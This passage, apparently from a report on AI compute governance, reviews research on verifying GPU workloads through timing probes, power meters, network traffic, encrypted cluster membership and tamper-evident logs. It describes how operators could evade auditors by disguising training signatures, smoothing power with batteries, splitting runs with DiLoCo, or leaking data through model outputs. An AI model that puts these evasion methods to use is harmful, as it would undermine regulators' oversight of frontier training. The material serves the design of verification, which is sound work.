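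Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, ask what an auditor could learn without any of these protections. They describe cases where the auditor can trust the host computer or Nvidia's secure mode, but focus on the case where both the host and the GPU may report false information. The auditor sends the chip a problem and times the answer, which takes longer if other work is competing for the same circuits. The team built four kinds of probe, each loading a different part of the chip.

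**Hash puzzles** ask for an input whose hash falls below a set value, and the only way to find one is to keep guessing. If a chip makes R guesses a second and each has a probability p of success, the average wait is 1/(Rp) seconds. Individual waits vary so much by chance that a single one is almost useless for estimating R. The typical error is 22% when averaging over 20 answers and 10% when averaging over 100. On a T4, an older Nvidia chip, answers came more slowly when a small language model was running at the same time, and more slowly still with a larger one.

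**Matrix puzzles** work similarly, but each guess requires the chip to multiply two large matrices, which occupies the tensor cores. The team used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on an H100. The auditor can check a product with five random tests, which together need roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. A wrong answer would pass all five with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Again, larger models running alongside caused longer delays.

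**Delay puzzles** require the chip to square a large number repeatedly. Each step uses the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a chain of squarings. The T4 ran 256 chains in parallel, and its answer times varied much less than with hash puzzles, so an auditor would need fewer timings. Delay puzzles run on the chip's general-purpose cores, and competing work on those cores slows the puzzles most.

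**Memory probes** check what the chip is storing. The auditor first fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data; the standard version of the chip has 80. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart in the tests, the auditor asks for a hash that requires reading scattered parts of that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer, and the times for the two cases didn't overlap. A 72-billion-weight model was too large to fit beside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and visibly delayed the answer.

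The three kinds of puzzle have to run continuously. During ten minutes of testing, they increased power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the language models that shared the chip. The memory probe used almost no extra power and barely affected speed, but it made most of the chip's memory unavailable. Losing that memory would be tolerable on a chip that is supposed to be idle but hard to accept on one that serves large models.

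Monfared and colleagues set no cut-off for a suspicious delay and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. A slow answer to a probe shows only that the chip was busy. The experiments don't show whether the probes could tell training from inference, because the competing workloads were language models producing text.

An operator could also have a different chip respond to a probe. The team proposes using tiny rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that did the work, but this would not distinguish two H100s, a gap the team accepts. The gap would be serious in a data centre with 20,000 identical chips, because an idle chip could respond in place of a busy one unless the auditor tested them all at once. For now, the probes are better suited to checking that chips are idle than to measuring a training run.

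### A public collection of telemetry

Much of the uncertainty about these methods comes from a lack of data. Frontier companies have the largest clusters but are unlikely to publish what each chip was doing, while independent researchers can label their runs accurately but have only a few GPUs. Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded clusters would publish their telemetry, labeled by whether it came from training, inference or other work. Researchers could use this data to build classifiers, try to fool them, and agree on standards. The clusters could later add network, power and electromagnetic measurements.

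The proposal is to start in Switzerland, where the Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. A public project used Alps to train Apertus, a language model with openly available weights and training data, so secrecy should be less of a concern. The scheme is modeled on Galmon, a volunteer network that tracks Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Volunteers set up Galmon within about two months of a week-long Galileo outage in 2019, during which the public had no independent way to monitor the satellites.

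The proposal acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, while GPU readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them. Also, nobody was trying to deceive Galmon's volunteers. A voluntary scheme would attract the operators that regulators worry about least, and it could do harm if a company used its participation to argue that it needed no stricter checks. The proposal responds that the data would be used to develop methods, and that verifying the companies of most concern would come later.

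Publishing the data would also help evaders, because an operator could use it to train a close copy of an auditor's classifier and test disguises on it in private, much as the evader did in Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round. Rahman and Tajdari released their own classifier anyway and invited others to defeat it, because they believe each published disguise makes the next version harder to evade.

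## Can electricity use reveal training compute?

A chip uses energy for every operation, and an auditor can measure its electricity use with a meter outside the chip, where the operator's software cannot change the reading. The auditor can use the total energy of a run to estimate how much computation the chips did, and moment-to-moment changes in power as evidence of what kind of computation it was. In the experiments published so far, power data has given weak estimates of the amount of computation but much better evidence of its kind.

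### From energy to FLOP

The conversion is a single multiplication:

total FLOP = energy × FLOP per joule

A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second. Suppose each chip in the example cluster accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the host computers, network and cooling. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips, or about 1.8 kW each, so 1.4 kW is reasonable for an older chip that draws less. Over 90 days the cluster would use

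20,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,160 hours ≈ 60 GWh, or 2.18 × 10^14 joules.

At 40% utilization, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second using 1,400 watts, or 2.86 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Multiplying this by the run's energy use in joules gives 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true size of the run.

The answer is right only because the calculation started from the true utilization, which an auditor would have to take from the developer. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, instead divide a machine's power into two parts:

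power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

Overhead is the power the machine draws regardless of how much arithmetic it does. A meter measures only total power, so the auditor has to assume the other values. If cooling and other equipment take 0.7 kW of the 1.4 kW, and the chip would draw 0.14 kW when idle, that leaves 0.56 kW for arithmetic, or 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The table shows how the estimate changes if the auditor knows these values only roughly.

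| Unknown quantity | Assumed range | Estimated size of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and other equipment, per chip | 0.6–0.8 kW | 5.1–7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Idle draw, per chip | 0.11–0.17 kW | 5.9–6.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Energy per operation | 1–2 picojoules | 4.4–8.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All three | As above | 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP |

With all three unknown, the top of the range passes the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The ranges are assumptions, but measured values vary in similar ways. Meta planned for cooling to use a tenth of the power at each main switchboard, but summer demand briefly exceeded the plan. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew 63 to 96 watts, depending on the workload it had just run.

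Energy per operation is the largest uncertainty because circuits use energy when their transistors switch, and how much they switch depends on the numbers being processed. Multiplying zeros switches few transistors, and numbers with more bits use more circuitry. On the A100, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to cause heavy switching. For 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. It also depends on the hardware generation. Meta found that a GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of an H100.

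Calibration helps when the operator cooperates. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) carried out almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of GPU and found that power rises roughly in a straight line with utilization. Fitting one line per kind of GPU predicted power with an average error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples processed together) reduced the error to about 1%.

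An auditor would have to use the line in reverse, to estimate utilization from power, which magnifies the error. On the A100, each percentage point of utilization added 4.5 watts. At the largest batch size, the chip averaged 28% utilization and 307 watts. The A100's average error of 11% is about 34 watts at that power, or 7.5 points of utilization, so the FLOP estimate would be off by about a quarter. The method fails at the smallest batch size because the chip still drew 189 watts when utilization fell to 0.4%.

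A small experiment, *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, estimated FLOP directly, using power and memory activity on a hobbyist's circuit board. After calibration, its average error was 4.5% across 21 training workloads. All of them used 32-bit numbers, and none was designed to mislead the estimator.

### Errors in the power sensor

These studies mostly relied on sensors built into the hardware. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and, on those they could physically access, checked the sensor readings against an external meter. Nvidia specified accuracy within 5 watts, but the error was proportional to the power drawn, usually up to about 5% either way, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts.

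Timing can cause larger errors. The A100 and H100 sensors measure for only 25 milliseconds in every 100, so they miss power use during the other 75. When an A100 ran a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the energy readings had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%. Independent errors would largely cancel across 20,000 chips, but a bias shared by all the chips would remain.

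A meter farther from the chip does not rely on the operator's software, but it also measures the power used by other equipment. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports a job during which the server used 210.9 kilojoules and the GPU running the job used 54.5. Seven idle GPUs, the host processor and the fans accounted for the difference. On another server, which several users shared, the reading overstated the job's energy by a factor of about 11. Meta found that its rack power supplies consistently read too high, and corrected the readings using sensors on the panels that feed several racks.

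### How much work a meter could miss

An operator who wants to hide work can exploit this uncertainty. Because the auditor can't tell whether the declared work needed a little energy or a lot, any limit has to allow for a lot. If the work needed only a little, undeclared computation could use the difference.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. They assumed that the auditor had confirmed the declared work and its format by other means. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the machine, energy limits the hidden share to

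*h* × (range of energy per declared operation ÷ energy per hidden operation) + an allowance for overhead.

The hidden work must also fit into the time left over. With 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work on an A100, the worst case is *h* = 0.42, and the energy limit is

0.42 × (1.09 ÷ 0.51) + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

The time limit is also 1.16, because the chip could spend the remaining 58% of its time on 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast. This is an upper bound, and possibly no real schedule can reach it. In a practical test, the team ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, one with hidden work and one without, and hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

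The bound falls as the auditor learns more. The last column gives the bound for the example cluster, whose full capacity over 90 days is 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the auditor knows, cumulatively | Largest hidden share | In the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Energy used when repeating the declared work at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
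| Any hidden work would cost at least as much energy as a real language model | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |

Only the bound in the last row would keep hidden work in the cluster below the European threshold of 10^25. That bound is hard to reach because nobody has a deployable way to confirm the clock speed from outside the chip. Without the clock speed, repeating the declared work leaves the bound at about 1. The measurements come from A100s tested one at a time, and the researchers offer no version for a whole facility, so the last column is only a rough guide.

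### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, and then start the next step. Each cycle takes about a second. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply for such clusters, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds during each pause. Published measurements suggest that the average drop across a facility is nearer 30%. If the example cluster's chips draw 0.7 kW each while computing, their combined power would fall by about 4 MW and recover about once a second.

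Chips that serve customers do not raise and lower their power use together. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, and separate groups of chips work independently, so the swings in their power use partly cancel. The combined swing of *N* chips grows in proportion to *N* when they move in unison, but only with the square root of *N* when they move independently. For 20,000 chips, the combined swing is 20,000 times that of one chip in the first case and about 141 times in the second.

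Ansari's survey found no false-alarm rates for tests based on electricity use, but three experiments have since provided some.

### A probe on one GPU

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. An operator could forge the on-chip telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari used, but not the readings of a probe the auditor owns. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings per second, of 17 language models, in training and in inference, and 25 other workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

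A single GPU doesn't wait for others, so the main clue was the weight update, when memory speed limits the GPU and the current briefly dips. The team then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%, and tested each one on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises. The remaining disguise hid a small adjustment among other work, and it had also best evaded Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier. The team's classifier caught 48–88% of those recordings, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the dip.

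The inference examples included prompt processing but not answer generation, which is much of what a chatbot does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested the published classifiers on new H200 recordings. The version trained on disguised workloads labelled all prompt processing as training. The other version made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one hidden training run.

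### A meter for the whole building

The example cluster would need 20,000 such probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether one meter at a building's power supply could replace them. Facility measurements are proprietary, so they simulated the data. In each simulation, a main workload, either a large training run or inference, took 90% of peak power, and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest.

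The detector looks for a regular beat between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. In a real run this beat drifts, because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady beat but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The team therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. This method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

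The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had nearly the same effect, because each reading then combines the power used during computing and during the pause.

The researchers tried eight disguises, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the tracker for long. They tested two forms of it in 200 simulated day-long runs each, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. They also trained a small model with 30 million weights to measure how much this variation hinders training.

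| Form of the disguise | Five-minute windows that escape | Day-long runs that escape | Extra compute to train equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 55% | None; all caught within six hours | 267% |
| Second form | 73% | 13% | 93%, or 81% after retuning |

Most of the runs that escaped the second form's test would have stayed hidden no matter how long the auditor watched. But if the 93% computation penalty held at full scale, the example cluster's run would grow from 6.2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and pass the American threshold. It is unknown whether the penalty would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

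The tracker detects a regular pattern in electricity use, which can come from training, but also from processing a large batch of documents overnight or from the circuit that controls a GPU's power. The pattern also does not show how large a run is, so an auditor could not use it to distinguish permitted small jobs from a prohibited large one. The study covers only training in which all chips work in step, and it did not model reinforcement learning.

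### Batteries, smoothing and mixed workloads

A battery between the chips and the meter could completely hide the regular rise and fall in power use by supplying power while the chips compute and recharging while they pause. This would not slow training, but the operator would pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost each time the battery charges and discharges.

Operators have good reason to install such storage because sudden swings of many megawatts can destabilize the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes proposed connection rules that would limit these swings. The *EasyRider* design stores energy in each rack and spreads changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues used $3,500 of parts to build a 10 kW unit that works with any training software (*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale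 Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, 2026). Buffering the 14 MW that the example cluster's chips draw would take 1,400 of these units, or about $5 million in parts, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

An auditor who finds smoothing equipment therefore can't treat it as evidence of cheating. Kimpson and colleagues suggest adding a second meter, either between the energy storage and the chips or on the storage itself, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

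Software can also smooth power draw. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) mentions an Nvidia "power burner" mode, which makes power fall more gradually when a job ends. This mode uses energy without doing useful computation, so it would also inflate an estimate of FLOP based on electricity use.

When several training jobs share a meter, their power swings can reinforce or partly cancel one another. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their swings cancel. Mixing in other work hides a training run less effectively. In the facility simulations, the tracker still found the main run when that run made up as little as 20% of the load. Mixing affects estimates of the run's energy use more than it affects detection, because the meter gives one total for every job in the building.

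### Learning only the declared work

The first two experiments depended on knowing what training looks like, so they might miss a new disguise. Kimpson's method instead looks for departures from declared work, so it needs no examples of training or disguises. The operator declares what a GPU will do, the auditor records the current during that work, and software later flags anything that doesn't match the recording.

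The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model of 168 million weights. The declared activities were generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but only about half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time.

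An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The software's alarm was on almost constantly during harmless non-AI computation, so an inspector would have to find the cause.

The method depends on two sets of reference recordings. One is used to train the software to recognize declared work, and the other to set how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. If the auditor leaves a declared activity out of both sets, the failure is obvious. When idle time was left out, the software was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time.

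If the operator trains a model while the auditor is recording, the software can fail without warning. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the software missed every window of the best-hidden run and raised no extra alarms on declared work. When training made up 7% of the recordings used to learn normal behaviour, it missed ordinary full-scale training too. It also missed all 188 episodes after an honest mistake, in which the threshold recordings included idle time but the recordings of normal behaviour did not.

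Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recordings and then test the monitor with known training. The test examples have to resemble the best-hidden work, because an easy test can give false reassurance. In the 5% case, the software still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The recordings also have to span several days, because with a reference from only one day, the software flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A company that serves many models under changing demand would have far more to declare and record, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

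## Can network traffic show which chips worked together?

A count of a chip's operations doesn't show which training run they were part of. Suppose the meters in the example cluster report a total of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If all 20,000 chips trained one model, the run used about six times the European threshold. If they worked in eight groups of 2,500, each training its own model, each run used about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and none reached the threshold. The counts would be the same in both cases because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a single chip in a large run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. An auditor therefore also needs a record of cluster membership, meaning which chips could exchange data and when.

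Chips that train a model together have to communicate, so traffic between them is evidence that they worked together. It is good evidence for conventional training, in which chips exchange large amounts of data at every step. Newer methods need far less communication and can make one run look like several.

### Links and traffic patterns

Data passes through faster links inside a server than between servers, and the links out of the building are slower still.

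| Link | What it connects | Typical speed | What a byte counter could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | GPUs in one server | 900 gigabytes per second for an H100 | Whether the server's GPUs shared their work |
| PCIe and a network card | Servers in one data centre | 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe | Whether a server took part in a larger job |
| Uplink | The data centre and the outside world | 12.5 gigabytes per second for each line | Whether the site exchanged data with other sites |

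A simple byte counter records how much data passed, but not where it went. To show which chips worked together, the meter would have to keep a separate count for each destination. Otherwise, the auditor would have to infer it from the timing of the traffic.

Training traffic is regular enough that it could plausibly show which chips worked together. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian et al., 2025) describes a typical job on 512 GPUs in 64 servers. The eight GPUs in each server split the matrices between them and communicate over NVLink. Eight servers form a pipeline, in which each server holds an eighth of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Eight of these pipelines train copies of the model on different data, then exchange results at the end of each round to keep the copies the same. Each GPU has its own network card, which exchanges data with only about nine of the 63 cards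 in the same position in the other servers.

The traffic also comes in bursts. The cards are nearly idle for much of a round, which typically lasts about 30 seconds in Alibaba's cloud, and become busy when the copies synchronize. Alibaba can't see its customers' models, so the team worked out each card's role from its throughput, read once a second, without looking inside the packets. Cards in matching positions have similar burst patterns, and cards early in the pipeline burst sooner. The system covers more than 40,000 GPUs and is meant to find network faults.

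An auditor would have a harder task than Alibaba, which already knows which GPUs a customer has rented for a job. The method uses the number of those GPUs when it sorts the cards into groups. An auditor would have to discover which GPUs belong to the job, in a building where the operator controls the cards and the software that reads them. Two unrelated jobs of the same design might also produce very similar bursts of traffic.

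### Encrypted cluster formation

Petrie and Aarne would control membership directly. In their design, the guarantee processor beside each chip manages the encryption of everything the chip sends, so another chip can read the data only if it has the key. Forming a cluster takes seven steps:

1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists every pair of devices that may communicate and in which direction. Each device has a unique ID.
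2. Each guarantee processor uses the graph to list the devices to which its chip will send data.
3. It obtains a public key for each of those devices. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message, but only the device with the matching private key can read it. The processor can look up the keys in a local table, or it can ask an outside body, which returns them with a certificate of approval.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
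5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients' processors decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Step 3 determines whether outsiders learn anything. If the processors use local tables, the protocol protects the traffic but sends outsiders no information. If the processors have to send a request to an outside body, that body receives a list of the chips in every cluster before work begins, and it can limit how long the chips may communicate or how much data they may send. The resulting record shows which chips were able to exchange data, but byte counters would still be needed to show whether they did.

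Petrie and Aarne's estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power assumes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

900 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second) ≈ 3.4%.

That figure is a share of the chip's peak speed for 8-bit integers. Encrypting only the PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for links running at full speed, and dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead. Modern network cards already contain such circuits, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor there. However, the NVLink traffic inside a server doesn't pass through its network card, so an auditor might have to assume that all of the server's chips worked together.

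The protocol uses one session key per sender because training often sends the same data to many chips. An attacker who breaks into one device can use the keys stored there to read or forge messages from every chip that sends data to it. Having each sender occasionally sign with its private key would make forgery harder. Some network switches add up the numbers that pass through them. They can't do this with encrypted data, so they would have to join the scheme.

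Even an accurate list of the chips in a cluster doesn't show where a run begins and ends. A developer could declare a series of jobs as unrelated when each one continues the last. To catch this, an auditor would have to track the data that enters the cluster as well as the chips in it. That tracking also matters when adding up FLOP across chips.

### Hashing traffic at the edge of the building

The encrypted protocol needs a processor that both sides trust at every node. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes equipment that needs no such processor and requires no changes to the chips. A gateway on every line between a data centre and the outside world would hash all data passing in either direction and send the auditor only the hashes.

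The auditor could later pick any hash, and the operator would send the data behind it to a separate secure facility. The facility would check that the data produces the same hash, then repeat the declared computation. The auditor would learn whether the check succeeded without seeing the data. After enough successful checks, the auditor could be confident that the declared work had left the chips little time for anything else.

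The operator fears that the gateway will leak secrets, and the auditor fears that the operator will use it to pass hidden messages. The design addresses both fears with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two copies without any electronics. The operator gets a copy of everything sent to the auditor and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. In the same way, the auditor's equipment can check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

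The gateway also overwrites parts of the packet headers that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one. Some of the replacement values have to be random. For these, each side commits to a random number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage for 100,000 GPUs that serve customers at 2,000 tokens per second each. In their worst case, every token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of data and a 32-byte hash. Over a year, this comes to:

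- **Hashes, which the auditor keeps:** 200 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).
- **Original data, which the operator keeps:** 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives.

The team estimates that the drives would cost less than 1% of what such a data centre costs. Hashing packets in larger groups and compressing the data could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. Larger groups also protect secrecy. With small groups, an auditor could hash every possible token and look for a match, unless the packets also contained something unpredictable, such as a timestamp.

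Nobody has yet built the proposed gateway, although most of its components are in commercial use. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single line at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. The design assumes that inspectors can rule out every other way for data to leave the building, such as a hidden radio link.

The operator could also hide data in a model's answers, because small hardware differences can prevent the computation from being repeated exactly. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already use it.

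The gateway has no taps inside the building, so it can't show which of the site's chips worked together or directly prevent hidden computation. It could contribute to a membership record by showing whether the site exchanged training data with chips elsewhere.

### Training across distant sites

Some developers already spread runs over several buildings. Google has linked large groups of chips within and across data centres for synchronous training, according to *multicluster training*, a collection of notes. Spreading out a run is appealing because ten one-gigawatt sites may be easier to supply with electricity than one ten-gigawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites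 of several gigawatts first.

Synchronizing at every step would require fast links between the sites. A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", relaxes this requirement. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps, then calculates how far its weights have moved. The system averages these changes across all the groups:

average change = (1 ÷ number of groups) × sum of (old weights − new weights)

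It uses the average to update a shared set of weights, and every group continues from those weights. This reduces the total traffic between groups by a factor of *H*. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that earlier experiments reduced communication by a factor of up to 500, with models of up to 10 billion weights.

Google published a version in April 2026 that also lets the groups run at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

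An auditor who only counted bytes could easily miss traffic this light. Cankaya and colleagues' 100,000 GPUs would send their customers up to 320 gigabits per second. Conventional training at 198 gigabits per second would increase that by more than half, but Google's 2–5 gigabits would increase it by less than 2%. With the same interval between exchanges and the same time per step, a model of 500 billion weights would need about 40 times as much traffic as Google's, and the resulting 80–200 gigabits per second would be much easier to notice. But Google's system exchanges each part of the model every 24 steps, and a developer who waited 500 steps would reduce the larger model's traffic to roughly 4–10 gigabits per second.

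The hashing gateway suits this problem better because the operator has to account for even small amounts of data. An operator might still hide 40 megabits per second in a model's answers, but that is a fiftieth of the speed of the slowest connection in Google's four-region run.

### What this does to membership records

Google's design would also be a problem for the encrypted protocol. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that each group sends its weights to a synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors. The groups communicate directly only when one recovers from a long failure. If the declared graph covered only AI chips, a run with eight groups would therefore appear as eight separate clusters. The example cluster could be split into eight groups of 2,500 chips, each apparently below the European threshold. To prevent this, the rules would have to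 require operators to declare the synchronizer as well.

Petrie and Aarne foresaw that developers might disguise results from another run as outside data. They suggested having an auditor approve such data or having the hardware delay it, and thought that even a delay of a few seconds might meaningfully slow chips that were secretly working in parallel. But with DiLoCo, if each step takes 30 seconds, groups of chips that synchronize every 500 steps exchange data only about once every four hours, so a delay of a few seconds would barely affect them. A delay of hours might slow them, but chips that answer customers couldn't work with a delay that long.

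Membership can also change during a run. In one of Google's tests, a run with four groups grew to 16 at times when extra chips were available. This shortened training by 38% without making the model worse. Google also combined two generations of chips in one run. A membership record would therefore need to show when each chip joined and left, and an auditor couldn't assume that the chips in a run are identical or start together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization of all the groups with approximate mixing, so an auditor might have to trace a run through a chain of partial exchanges.

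Traffic inside each group remains heavy, so an auditor could still identify the groups and estimate a minimum size for the run. To determine the run's full size, the auditor would have to establish whether the groups shared weights.

The published experiments are much smaller than a frontier run. Google's paper includes a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The example cluster's run is about 2,000 times larger. *DiLoCoX* (2025) targets models with more than 100 billion weights and reports a 357-fold speed-up in distributed training.

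Evidence on whether DiLoCo lowers model quality is mixed. After further training, Google's 5-billion-weight DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, against 21.4 for its conventionally trained counterpart, but 35.4 against 23.8 in mathematics. Google's paper also notes that the nanochat study's version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research showing that these methods became more effective as models grew, and Google reports the same trend. Regulators therefore can't count on a loss of quality to keep large runs on a single tightly connected cluster.

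## How can a usage log reveal tampering?

A chip's operation counts and cluster records may sit on the operator's disks for months before an auditor reads them. Cryptography can make the operator's changes to them detectable, though it can't prevent them. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey described a basic design in 1998 for devices such as electronic wallets, whose holders may have a motive to falsify the record. They accepted that only special hardware, such as a printer or a write-once disc, can stop someone from deleting a log, so they aimed to let the auditor notice when it had been tampered with.

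### A chain of four readings

Suppose one chip in the example cluster logs its operations every minute. At 40% utilization, it performs about 24 quadrillion (2.4 × 10^16) FLOP in that time. The chip hashes its first reading, then hashes each later reading together with the hash before it:

new hash = hash(previous hash, new reading)

The table shows four invented readings. A real hash is usually 32 bytes long, so these four-character hashes are also invented.

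| Minute | Reading (quadrillion FLOP) | Original hash | Hash if minute 2 is changed to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| 2 | 25 | c19e | 08d4 |
| 3 | 23 | 52b7 | e6a1 |
| 4 | 24 | a80d | 3c95 |

If the operator changes the reading for minute 2 from 25 to 5 and leaves the hashes alone, the reading no longer matches its hash, c19e. If the operator corrects that hash, the one for minute 3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An operator who recalculates them all gets a consistent chain that ends in 3c95. An auditor who had already noted down a80d would detect the change, but one who had never seen the log before would find nothing wrong.

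### Signatures and erased keys

The chip can stop the operator from passing off a recalculated chain as genuine by signing the latest hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. The operator can calculate 3c95 but can't sign it. One signature on a80d protects all four readings, because the hash depends on each of them. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own keys, so that no copy of the private key exists elsewhere, and that a registry hold the public key that auditors use to check the signatures.

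A permanent key would still be a weakness. Someone who extracted it on day 60 could rewrite all 60 days of the log and sign the result. Schneier and Kelsey therefore change the key after every entry. Their keys produce authentication codes, which serve the same purpose as signatures but require the auditor to hold the same secret as the chip. For each reading, the chip would:

1. add the reading to the hash chain;
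2. use the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new hash;
3. hash the current key to make the next one;
4. permanently erase the current key.

Nobody can run a hash backwards, so a thief who steals the key on day 60 can't recover any earlier key. The thief can't forge the first 86,400 readings, but can forge any reading after that. Bellare and Yee (2001) apply the same principle, which they call forward security, to access logs on computers that intruders might take over.

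The auditor in Schneier and Kelsey's design knows the first key and can derive all the others, so the auditor could forge entries too. Between rival governments, an operator could then dismiss an incriminating log as the auditor's invention. A later version by Jason Holt uses digital signatures, and Kelsey calls it "far more practical" in an email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006). For example, a chip could create a new pair of keys each day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. An auditor would need only the first public key to check the whole series. The chip couldn't safely keep a permanent key that can approve new ones, because a thief could use it to create keys for past dates.

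### Proving one entry out of 129,600

A log that records one reading a minute for ninety days has 129,600 entries. To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, the operator has to supply the data for every later entry, which averages about 64,800 hashes, or 2.1 megabytes. That is manageable for one chip, but proving one reading from each of 20,000 chips takes about 41 gigabytes.

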